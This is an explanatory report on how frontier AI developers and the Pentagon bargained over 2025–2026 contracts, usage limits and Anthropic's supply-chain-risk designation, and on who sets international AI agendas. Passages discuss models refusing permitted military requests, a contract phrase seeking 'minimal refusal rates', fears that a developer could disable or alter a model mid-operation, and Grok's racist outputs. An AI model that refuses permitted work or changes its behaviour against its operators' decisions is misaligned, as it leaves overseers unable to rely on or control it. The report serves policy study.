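# Talks between AI developers and defence ministries, and who decides which AI risks reach international agendas

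## How developers and governments bargain, and what it means to set an agenda

Governments and the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) settle many questions about it between themselves. A defence ministry and a company may agree in a contract what soldiers can do with an AI model, who else can have it, and how early officials see the next version. Few outsiders read these contracts. Governments also discuss the risks of AI at the United Nations and at international summits, where most states have no company able to build such a model. The few that do, above all the United States and China, can join these talks, leave them or press for a narrower subject. It is unclear how far a lead in the technology lets a state choose the risks that everyone else discusses.

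A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can summarise a report, write software or compare plans without separate training for each job. A developer is a company that trains such models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States or Mistral in France. A bilateral channel is direct dealing between one developer and one government body, through contracts, negotiations or tests, without other states or members of the public. A multilateral forum is a meeting or body in which many states take part.

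### Why armed forces buy frontier models

The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, by a Harvard study group, lists military uses of AI that include war-gaming, forecasting equipment maintenance and planning supplies. Most of these are decision-support systems, which give commanders analysis, targets or recommended actions but leave the decision to them. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

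A ministry could in principle train its own model, but the hardware alone is expensive. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the hardware cost of Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, at $7 billion. The Belfer Center group cites an estimate of $9.2 billion for all military spending on AI worldwide in 2023. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has a budget of more than $800 billion a year and could pay for such a machine. But it would also need researchers, chips and data, all of which companies have in greater supply, and it would have to keep spending, since the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. Over those years, Pilz and colleagues found, companies' share of the computing power in their data rose from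 40% to 80%. The best company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and the best public ones 1.9-fold, so the public sector was falling further behind even while it expanded.

Smaller states have even fewer options. They can license a model, use an open-weight one, or do without. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained numbers that make it work, so anyone can download, run and adapt the model, and the developer cannot take it back afterwards.

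The United States had about 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, and China had 15%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel took these shares from Pilz and colleagues, whose data stop in March 2025 and cover an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity. The data also record where a machine is but not who uses it, and a firm in Paris can rent time on a machine in Texas. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records, is that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

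The gap is smaller when measured by models. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13, so China made about a third of the total with a much smaller share of the machines. Private firms made 91% of the models. The United Nations panel concludes that many decisions about safeguards, access and release "sit inside private firms", which is why a government that wants a say in them has to talk to a company.

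### What each side brings to the talks

The developer controls the model and two kinds of limit on its use. Its usage policy sets rules on what customers may do, and its safeguards are technical measures that make the model refuse or block certain uses. The policy works only if the customer follows it or the developer can detect a breach, which is presumably harder on a classified network. Safeguards work without monitoring, but they can also block uses that the policy allows.

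*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes how this control can affect military decisions. A developer can write restrictions into the model or the contract. An update that improves most answers may also change which requests the model refuses. The developer can suspend access, and the known possibility of suspension can itself give it influence. This matters more once a command has built its routines around one product. The developer also holds the information an auditor would need to work out why the model refused a request in a crisis. Staff may gradually come to see whatever the product allows as normal. All of this can happen without bad intentions. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how often any of it happens, so it is better read as a list of reasonable concerns for a ministry than as an empirical finding.

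Governments offer developers money, classified data and permission to work with that data, a kind of access that is hard to get elsewhere. They also write the procurement rules. One clause, the lawful-use term, lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, without further limits set by the developer. A government may also ask for prerelease access, which lets it use a model before the public can. Governments also have legal powers that ordinary customers lack. In the United States, the government can issue a supply-chain-risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which can bar the supplier from defence work. The Pentagon used this power in 2026 in its dispute with Anthropic over two limits on use.

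### A bargaining example with invented numbers

Suppose a ministry values model A at 100 without restrictions and at 90 with its developer's restrictions. A rival model, B, has no restrictions and is worth 80 to the ministry. All three options cost the same. The ministry would like the restrictions on A removed and may threaten to buy B, but carrying out the threat would leave it with 80 instead of 90. So it complains about the restrictions but still signs the contract for A.

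As B improves, the ministry still does better with restricted A until B is worth more than 90. Once B is worth 95, the ministry gains 5 by switching to it. The developer of A has changed nothing, but the ministry no longer accepts its limits because a competitor has caught up. The developer could offer a discount of more than 5, or hope that B's developer adopts the same limits. If those also took 10 off B's value, B would be worth 85 and the ministry would return to restricted A. Developers who adopt the same limits are in a much stronger position than one who adopts them alone.

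With B at 95, the developer must choose between the contract and its limits, and its choice depends on how much it values each. Suppose the contract is worth 30 to it and keeping its limits is worth 40, because it believes the barred uses are dirty or dangerous, or because its staff and other customers care. It then gives up the contract. But if the government can penalise a refusal by 25, for example with a designation that frightens off other buyers, keeping the limits leaves the developer with 15 and dropping them leaves it with 30, so it drops them.

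| Value of B | Penalty for refusing | Developer keeps limits | Developer drops limits | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | none | 30 + 40 = 70 | 30 | Ministry buys restricted A |
| 95 | none | 40 | 30 | Ministry buys B |
| 95 | 25 | 40 − 25 = 15 | 30 | Ministry buys unrestricted A |
| 80 | 25 | 40 − 25 = 15 | 30 | Ministry buys unrestricted A, if the developer believes the threat |

Any penalty above 10 is enough in this example, because the limits are worth 10 more to the developer than the contract. But the developer will discount the penalty of 25 if it expects a court to strike it down, and will hold out if it puts the chance of the penalty surviving below 40%.

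In the bottom row, B is still a poor substitute, and in an ordinary market the ministry would have accepted the restrictions. The threat gets it the full 100. If the ministry carried out the threat, it would lose A and fall back to 80, so a developer who knows this may refuse to give in. A government might accept that loss anyway as a warning to its other suppliers.

The 10 points the ministry loses under the restrictions need not come from anything it plans to do. A ministry that doesn't intend to use a model in the forbidden way is unaffected in practice, but it may still object to a supplier deciding what is allowed. Wei and Shu call the state's authority over how AI enters its own decisions "decision sovereignty". If the dispute is about that authority, a promise never to use the model in the forbidden way does little to resolve it.

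The value developers placed on their own limits on military use changed considerably in the years before 2025. Google was a contractor on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed a letter in April 2018 asking the company to pull out, and that a dozen resignations followed. On 1 June executives told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019, though The Intercept (2018) reported that they did not rule out other military AI work. Palantir, a data-analysis company with a long record of defence contracts, took up the project. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, when the company deleted those words, The Intercept (2024) reported. Within days, an OpenAI vice-president told an interviewer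 in Davos that the company was building cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon, according to NBC San Diego. In late 2024 Anthropic partnered with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to supply its Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies. The Belfer Center group also counts Google and Meta among the firms that once banned military use and later lifted the ban. The public record does not settle whether the contracts had become worth more to these companies or the limits worth less, but staff pressure seems to have lost force. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judges employees' leverage over a newer Pentagon contract to be limited.

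### What it means to set an agenda

A bargain between a ministry and a developer ends in a decision that someone with enough access could look up. Political scientists have long argued about how to study power that doesn't produce a decision. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied who ran New Haven by looking at decisions on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. He counted people as influential if they got proposals adopted or blocked, and found that different people were most influential in each field. A year later, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in "Two Faces of Power". They agreed that A exercises power over B by taking part in decisions that affect B, but argued that A also does so by creating or reinforcing values and institutional practices that limit public debate to issues fairly harmless to A. B then never gets to raise the issue that would hurt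 A, and a researcher who studies only decisions will miss this kind of power.

"Two Faces of Power" gives the example of a professor who has a grievance against a long-standing policy of his university. Alone in his office, he resolves to attack it at the next faculty meeting, but at the meeting he says nothing, perhaps because he fears looking disloyal or expects to be a minority of one. Nobody votes him down or threatens him, and the minutes would contain no sign of his objection.

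For AI, agenda-setting means influence over which problems a forum discusses, which is separate from influence over what it decides. A state that fails to keep a subject off the agenda can still block every agreement on it. A forum can also adopt a text by consensus because someone removed the difficult subject months earlier.

The idea has drawn criticism. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, points out that Bachrach and Baratz criticised only one of the six measures of influence in Dahl's book, and that Dahl had himself written about agenda control in 1953. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) makes a more damaging criticism for anyone applying the concept. It argues that the concept conflates covert control, where someone deliberately keeps an issue out, with a general bias in the rules and habits of a place, and that it does not help with empirical work. This criticism has some merit,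 because one can "explain" any silence by hidden power if no evidence could count against the explanation. The remedy is to look for traces of that power, such as a written mandate that excludes a subject, a paragraph in a draft that is missing from the final text, or a delegation that stopped coming.

### How leading states could shape what a forum discusses

Technically advanced states, meaning those whose companies build frontier models and hold most of the computing power, have at least three ways to do this.

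The states where frontier AI developers are based can join a forum or leave it. Rules for frontier models have little effect without them, so the other members have a reason to avoid subjects that would drive them away. These leading states can also send junior officials or set up forums of their own. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States took part at working level in the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, while China was gathering signatures for a new World AI Cooperation Organization.

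They can limit the mandate, which defines what a body may work on. The General Assembly resolution that set up that dialogue and the UN scientific panel confines both to "the non-military domain". This is a very clear sign of agenda-setting, since it excludes a whole class of risks before the first meeting. However, it is unclear from the wording who wanted the limit, and states with no frontier developer may have had their own reasons to keep military matters in other UN bodies.

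To discuss a risk, a forum needs some reason to think it is real, and for frontier models the best evidence comes from tests on the models themselves. Companies hold this evidence first, and the United Nations panel notes that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. A state therefore benefits from having a bilateral channel to the companies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, has agreements with five developers, Tanner and colleagues write. A diplomat from a country without such agreements has to argue from published summaries.

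Two other explanations could account for many of the same silences. One is that states have different priorities. The organisers of the Geneva dialogue collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means helping states that lack the computing power, skills or institutions to use and govern AI. A forum of governments could therefore spend its time on capacity-building without any leading state having pushed safety aside. Baldwin raises a similar doubt about a well-known study of air pollution in Gary, Indiana, a steel town whose workers put up with poisonous air. Their tolerance of it looks like suppression only if one ignores that they may have feared for their jobs.

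The other explanation is that poorer states lack diplomatic staff and expertise. The UN's trade and development body counted 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions of AI governance, and fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, also finds that only a few states take part continuously in the most important forums, although he holds that states, not companies, still have the decisive say over agendas. The figure of 118 is only partial evidence of a staff shortage, because some countries may be absent from a forum like the G7 because they were not invited, which reflects the power of leading states. Most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to keep up, according to the United Nations panel.

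The explanations can all be partly true, but each implies a different pattern. If technical leadership decides, we would expect subjects to come and go depending on whether the leading states attend and help draft the texts, and the missing subjects to be those that would require those states to give something up. If priorities decide, we would expect a forum to keep the same subjects when a leading state walks out. If poorer states lack people to send, we would expect them to say little about technical questions in every forum, whoever runs it, and to start raising them once they have someone to send.

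## The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four American developers to build AI prototypes for the armed forces. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which is responsible for spreading AI through the department, made the first award to OpenAI on 16 June. Three more followed on 14 July, to Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company. That day the CDAO (2025) named xAI as the fourth winner, so xAI presumably signed through AIQ Phase.

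The $200 million is a spending limit, and at signing the Pentagon set aside only $1,999,998 for each company, about 1% of that limit, according to the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) and *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025). HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a copy of the procurement record, shows that the sum for OpenAI had grown by one dollar by the end of March 2026. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that OpenAI had a little-noticed contract worth more than that sum, $3.5 million for "AI platform training" at US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. Even the full $200 million, spread over two years, would have come to only about 1% a year of the $9 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was projecting at the end of 2025. Sums this small explain little about why a developer accepts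 or refuses the Pentagon's terms. Later contracts, access to classified work and good relations with the government are likelier reasons.

### An agreement outside the procurement rulebook

All four deals are prototype "other transaction agreements". Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which supplies standard clauses on matters such as pricing, audits and rights in data. Other transaction agreements are also legally binding, but the regulation does not cover them. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes them as a flexible way to pay for research and prototypes without all the rules of a traditional contract. According to the record of OpenAI's deal, the company is exempt from two ordinary requirements, following federal cost accounting standards and having a subcontracting plan. The CDAO issued the awards under its own purchasing authority and presented them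 as proof that the Pentagon can buy as fast as technology changes.

Speed is a reasonable aim when models go out of date within months. But this form of agreement also leaves the two sides to write more of the terms themselves, whereas an ordinary contract takes much of its text from public regulations. The result therefore depends more on each side's bargaining power.

A prototype agreement can also lead to a much bigger purchase without a new competition. For example, the list that announced OpenAI's award includes a Navy contract of up to $96 million for Booz Allen Hamilton to install and maintain wireless networks for civilian mariners. The Navy awarded it without competition, under an exception for production that follows a prototype. US law allows this if, among other conditions, the agency used competitive procedures to choose the prototype's builder. OpenAI's record lists its agreement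 as "competed".

An early contract was therefore valuable, but it did not guarantee a later one. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reports that by May 2026 eight companies had agreements to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Some of them had not been among the four companies with 2025 contracts, and Anthropic, one of those four, was not among the eight.

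### What the companies agreed to build

The 2025 announcements were vague about the work. The CDAO referred to "agentic AI workflows", sequences of tasks that a model carries out with little supervision, but *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) noted that the office did not name the missions. An official used the same phrase to Breaking Defense (2025), which likened the agents to virtual personal assistants doing mundane jobs. OpenAI's post focused on administration, such as helping service members get health care, and on cyber defence. SiliconANGLE (2025) pointed out that the post left out the word "warfighting", which appeared in the Pentagon's notice of the same award.

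Much more about the contracts became public in September 2026. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages that Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped with the lawsuit and put the documents online. The documents include the four original agreements and some later amendments, but the Pentagon blacked out large parts of them.

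The stated purpose is very broad. The companies are to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" anywhere in the armed forces, with applications from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". The comparison with virtual assistants can still be accurate, because software that collects, summarises and forwards documents is useful for both a travel claim and a list of targets. The purpose clause covers both, so the contract leaves the choice of military uses to later decisions between the Pentagon and each company.

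### Sharing information and engineers

All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision, under which the company and the Pentagon share data with each other. Anthropic had announced a similar plan in 2025 to exchange "technical insights, performance data, and operational feedback". It also planned to fine-tune prototypes (train an existing model further) on Pentagon data, and to use its risk forecasting to help defence experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI.

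Such an exchange has a good safety argument behind it. The company knows its model's weaknesses best, the Pentagon knows the conditions it will be used in, and each needs the other's knowledge to prevent accidents. The exchange also gives the government early evidence of problems. If a model systematically misread intelligence reports, for example, the Pentagon and the developer could both learn of it long before any other state did.

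An amendment of 27 February 2026 extended OpenAI's agreement to classified networks. It also provides for company engineers to work inside the military and help staff set up and use the system. They may go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* presents the engineers as one of its protections. They hold security clearances, and the company says that cleared safety and alignment researchers will also be "in the loop".

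Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies machine learning in military conflict, told Biddle that engineers are working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She thinks the labs are much more closely involved in military AI than outsiders had understood, and that this casts doubt on the limits they profess. The documents support her claim that they work closely together, but are weaker evidence of what they are building, because the purpose clause would fit a supply-planning tool as well as a targeting tool and the redactions hide many of the details. An engineer on site might notice a misuse that OpenAI could never detect from outside a classified network, but OpenAI's account does not address the fact that the same engineer is there to make the customer's project succeed.

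The Pentagon and the other companies describe the relationship in more ordinary terms. The CDAO called its approach "commercial-first" and said that the awards would help companies understand national security needs. Kelly (2025), a Google vice-president, wrote of a "long-standing collaboration" with the Pentagon, a phrase that omits Google's retreat from Project Maven in 2018. These descriptions are compatible with Goodfriend's, because when the Pentagon teaches a company what the military needs and then pays it to build prototypes, the company is helping to design military uses.

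The arrangement also gives the company a part in judging whether the product is good enough. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* objects that industry leaders are gaining a policymaking role in the purchase, testing and oversight of technology from which they profit. The Pentagon was not well placed to do this work alone, since the CDAO had important vacancies in June 2025, amid rumours that the department might cut the office. Albon reports that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had recently made racist and antisemitic comments after an update and called itself "MechaHitler". When DefenseScoop asked what early work had shown that the companies' models could be trusted for military use, a defence official replied that the department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during prototyping. Assessing risks at that stage is normal, but it puts the risk assessment in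 the same agreement as the product development.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

One document in the release, labelled P00003, the number of an amendment to OpenAI's agreement, lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among its deliverables. It defines these as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates".

OpenAI disputes that it agreed to this. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, records OpenAI's consent to an amendment with that number. OpenAI replied that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the Pentagon had then removed it. The records request had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer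 representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation, and some days later said that the document was not final. A Pentagon spokesman added that the phrase is in no "active" contract with OpenAI. That would be true even if OpenAI had signed the wording and a later amendment had replaced it, but OpenAI says more broadly that it "never agreed" to any such requirement. The amendment of 27 February has a section under the same heading, but the Pentagon blacked out all of its text.

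OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because drafts of an amendment could well go back and forth under one number. Only the unredacted contract would settle the matter. Either way, the Pentagon wanted the wording, since OpenAI itself says the department proposed it.

It is less clear how much the wording would have changed. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, takes it to mean a model with few safeguards or none. It could also mean only that the model should refuse less than the consumer version, which any military version probably has to do. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined to help rank targets for drone strikes when The Intercept tried it, and an air force would have little use for a model that refuses every question about airstrikes. But the clause does not list requests the model should still refuse, so nothing in it would have stopped the Pentagon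 from asking for fewer and fewer refusals. OpenAI has said publicly that it is "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work, but that statement does not specify which safeguards are key.

Control over later updates also matters for refusals. In August 2025, a month after the awards, the Pentagon issued guidance on intellectual property in AI programmes. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) explains that the guidance is meant to secure the rights the department needs to use, maintain, repair and upgrade AI systems for as long as it has them. A ministry with strong rights of this kind depends less on the developer's goodwill. However, the guidance is general, and each agreement still has to settle what the Pentagon may do with a particular model.

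### Permitted uses

In 2025 the companies spoke as though their own usage policies would still apply. OpenAI's June post said all uses had to follow its policies, which at the time banned using its models to develop or control weapons, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic cited its "strict usage policies" as one reason its Claude models suited sensitive government work. A ban on developing weapons seems hard to reconcile with a contract for "warfighting" prototypes, unless "warfighting" covers only planning, analysis and other support.

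The Pentagon soon decided it did not want such policies at all. Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) reports that the department's January 2026 AI strategy envisages no usage limits beyond those in statute and a new contract clause permitting "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to accept these terms without two exceptions, which led to its break with the department. OpenAI signed, and says its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and making high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept reads the same deal as allowing anything the government considers legal. Both descriptions could be accurate if OpenAI's limits forbid only what the law already forbids.

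A lawful-use term may restrain a government very little. The newsletter writer inrearkansas, in *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, argues that a customer does not breach such a term by doing something only arguably illegal, and that courts have decided too few national security cases to make clear what is illegal. The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) calls lawfulness a minimum standard that does not settle whether protections for civil liberties and technical safety are adequate.

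### Contract terms in place of public rules

These agreements determine whether a commercial model may help to choose targets, how readily it refuses an order and whether a company's employees work inside a combatant command. Congress could instead decide these questions by statute, after hearings and a recorded vote, or the Pentagon could do so in a published directive, as it has partly done for autonomous weapons.

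A firm limit in a contract could bind the Pentagon more tightly than its own directive does. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive almost whenever it likes, but it normally needs the company's consent to change a contract term. The directive on autonomous weapons also deals more with testing and compliance than with forbidding particular uses, according to inrearkansas. However, a contractual limit covers only one company's products, depends on that company to enforce it, and lasts only as long as the agreement, which in OpenAI's case now runs to June 2027. The Federation of American Scientists holds that company red lines without enforceable technical and contractual safeguards are mostly signalling.

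Khlaaf objects to this way of making rules even where the limits are strict. She thinks the state is obliged to make decisions about targeting and about the guardrails on its use of force, and that private companies should not take on that obligation. The Pentagon makes a similar complaint about suppliers who restrict it. But Khlaaf is also alarmed by models without safeguards, so removing the company's limits would not be enough to satisfy her. A statute would come closer, because it would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

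### Who can see the terms

Little information about these agreements is public. Poulson explains that other transaction agreements do not appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main spending tracker, because they fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Anyone could search for them anonymously in another federal database until late February 2026, when its website began sending visitors to a system that requires an account. The government's entire description of Anthropic's agreement, in HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*, is "Frontier AI Anthropic Prototype".

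The main way to learn more is a freedom-of-information request, which is slow and unreliable. The Intercept had to sue for its documents and published them nearly 14 months after the July awards. In a smaller case, 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* reports that an Air Force laboratory answered a request about a generative AI project, which had cost more than $100,000, with page after page completely blacked out.

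Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, since a contract may reveal military capabilities or trade secrets. The case is weaker for the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment, which the Pentagon blacked out completely. Details of the monitoring might help someone evade it, but disclosing who does the monitoring and whether the company can object to a use would presumably do little harm. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but this proves little so far because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts when it published.

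The full texts are secret, so outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. On 2 March 2026, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon had assured it that military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use its services. OpenAI had an active contract with Cyber Command at the time, and a single officer has often led both Cyber Command and the NSA. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, so the announcement may have been accurate, but few readers could have known about the Cyber Command contract.

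A developer may also know little about how a military uses its tools under their agreement. Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran. He said he did not know.

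## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over two limits on use

Anthropic wrote a separate usage policy for the Pentagon's work with Claude. By January 2026 this policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence, but it had always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a lawful-use term covering the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

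These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of the two lawsuits that followed. Outsiders know far more about these talks than about the 2025 contracts, because the government filed its whole record of the decision, including the negotiators' emails, on the court's public docket.

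### What each side wanted

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. On weapons, Amodei argued on technical grounds that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He wrote on 15 January that Anthropic's proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and did not second-guess the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. His main argument on surveillance was that AI makes possible forms of it that existing law was not written to address. He also had a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

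*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), dated 26 February, gives the most exact public wording of the two exceptions, "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons". Amodei used the second term for weapons that leave people "out of the loop entirely" when choosing and attacking targets. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work and partly autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable but the Pentagon had not accepted. The limit on weapons could therefore have lapsed as the models improved, whereas the limit on surveillance was a matter of principle, and better models would make the surveillance problem worse.

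On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered Pentagon officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. In February, according to the Maryland radio station WFMD, his spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he described as illegal. Parnell said it also did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement.

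Anthropic and the Pentagon were probably talking about different things on surveillance, though it may look as if they disagreed only about who should write the limits down. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine these into a picture of anyone's life. If that is legal, a lawful-use term permits it, and Parnell's assurance about illegal surveillance does not cover it. The two sides were closer on weapons, but a spokesman's statement of what the department currently wants does not bind it in the future.

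Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call Anthropic in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic was presumably trying to be flexible, but an official responsible for military operations would have heard the offer as a demand for a veto. A limit without exceptions would have avoided this problem, but it could have blocked a use that both sides thought justified.

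In the other incident, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Michael wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses press reports in the court record to identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the contractor as Palantir. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Nobody disputes that, before the Pentagon took any action, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to the contractor's use of Claude. The government never identified anything the company had done to stop that use.

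### The deadline and the threats

By mid-February, newspapers were reporting the dispute. Scientific American reported that a senior official had told Axios the government would make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand like this".

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not contest, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the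 government compel companies to supply what national security requires.

Amodei called the threats to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to compel it to supply Claude "inherently contradictory", since the first treats Claude as a danger and the second treats it as essential. They do conflict, although each added to the pressure on Anthropic to agree. Because a supply-chain-risk designation has to rest on an actual risk, the threat to compel supply later became evidence against the government in court.

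Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to their request", that the Pentagon was free to choose another contractor, and that Anthropic would help with the transition.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" that was trying to "strong-arm" the department. Hegseth then accused the company, in his own post, of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He directed the Pentagon to designate it a supply-chain risk and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army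 from using Claude to answer customers' emails. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

The official reasoning came afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. In it, Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the risk had grown when the company insisted on limits beyond those set by law, and again when it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day.

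The talks continued anyway. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of its designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here." Lin's order quotes the email but not the attached clause, so it is unclear which side had changed its position. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, published the following day, Amodei (2026) described the recent talks as productive. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked message to staff, in which he had dismissed the safety terms of OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" and blamed the Pentagon's hostility partly on Anthropic's failure to support Trump.

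### Two designations under two statutes

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws at once. Congress passed Section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces as part of the defence authorisation act for 2011, out of concern that global supply chains left military networks open to attack. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (the 2018 Act) applies to purchasing across the federal government, though Hegseth used it only for the Pentagon's purchases. The two laws define a supply-chain risk similarly, but the differences later proved decisive.

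| | Section 3252 | The 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| What this designation bars | Anthropic as contractor or subcontractor on national security systems | Claude in the Pentagon's supply chain, including its contractors' work on its information systems |
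| Which court reviews it | A federal trial court | The appeals court in Washington |
| Result by November 2026 | Set aside on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September, with a rehearing petition pending |

Neither designation went as far as Hegseth's post. Section 3252 does not authorise Hegseth to bar a company from working with other agencies, or to order contractors to stop unrelated business with it. Amodei told customers on 5 March that the designation affected only work done directly for Pentagon contracts.

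Many customers were alarmed anyway. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic about the measures, and a partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from Pentagon-related customers by 50–100% and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The estimated total loss was many times the maximum value of its own Pentagon agreement.

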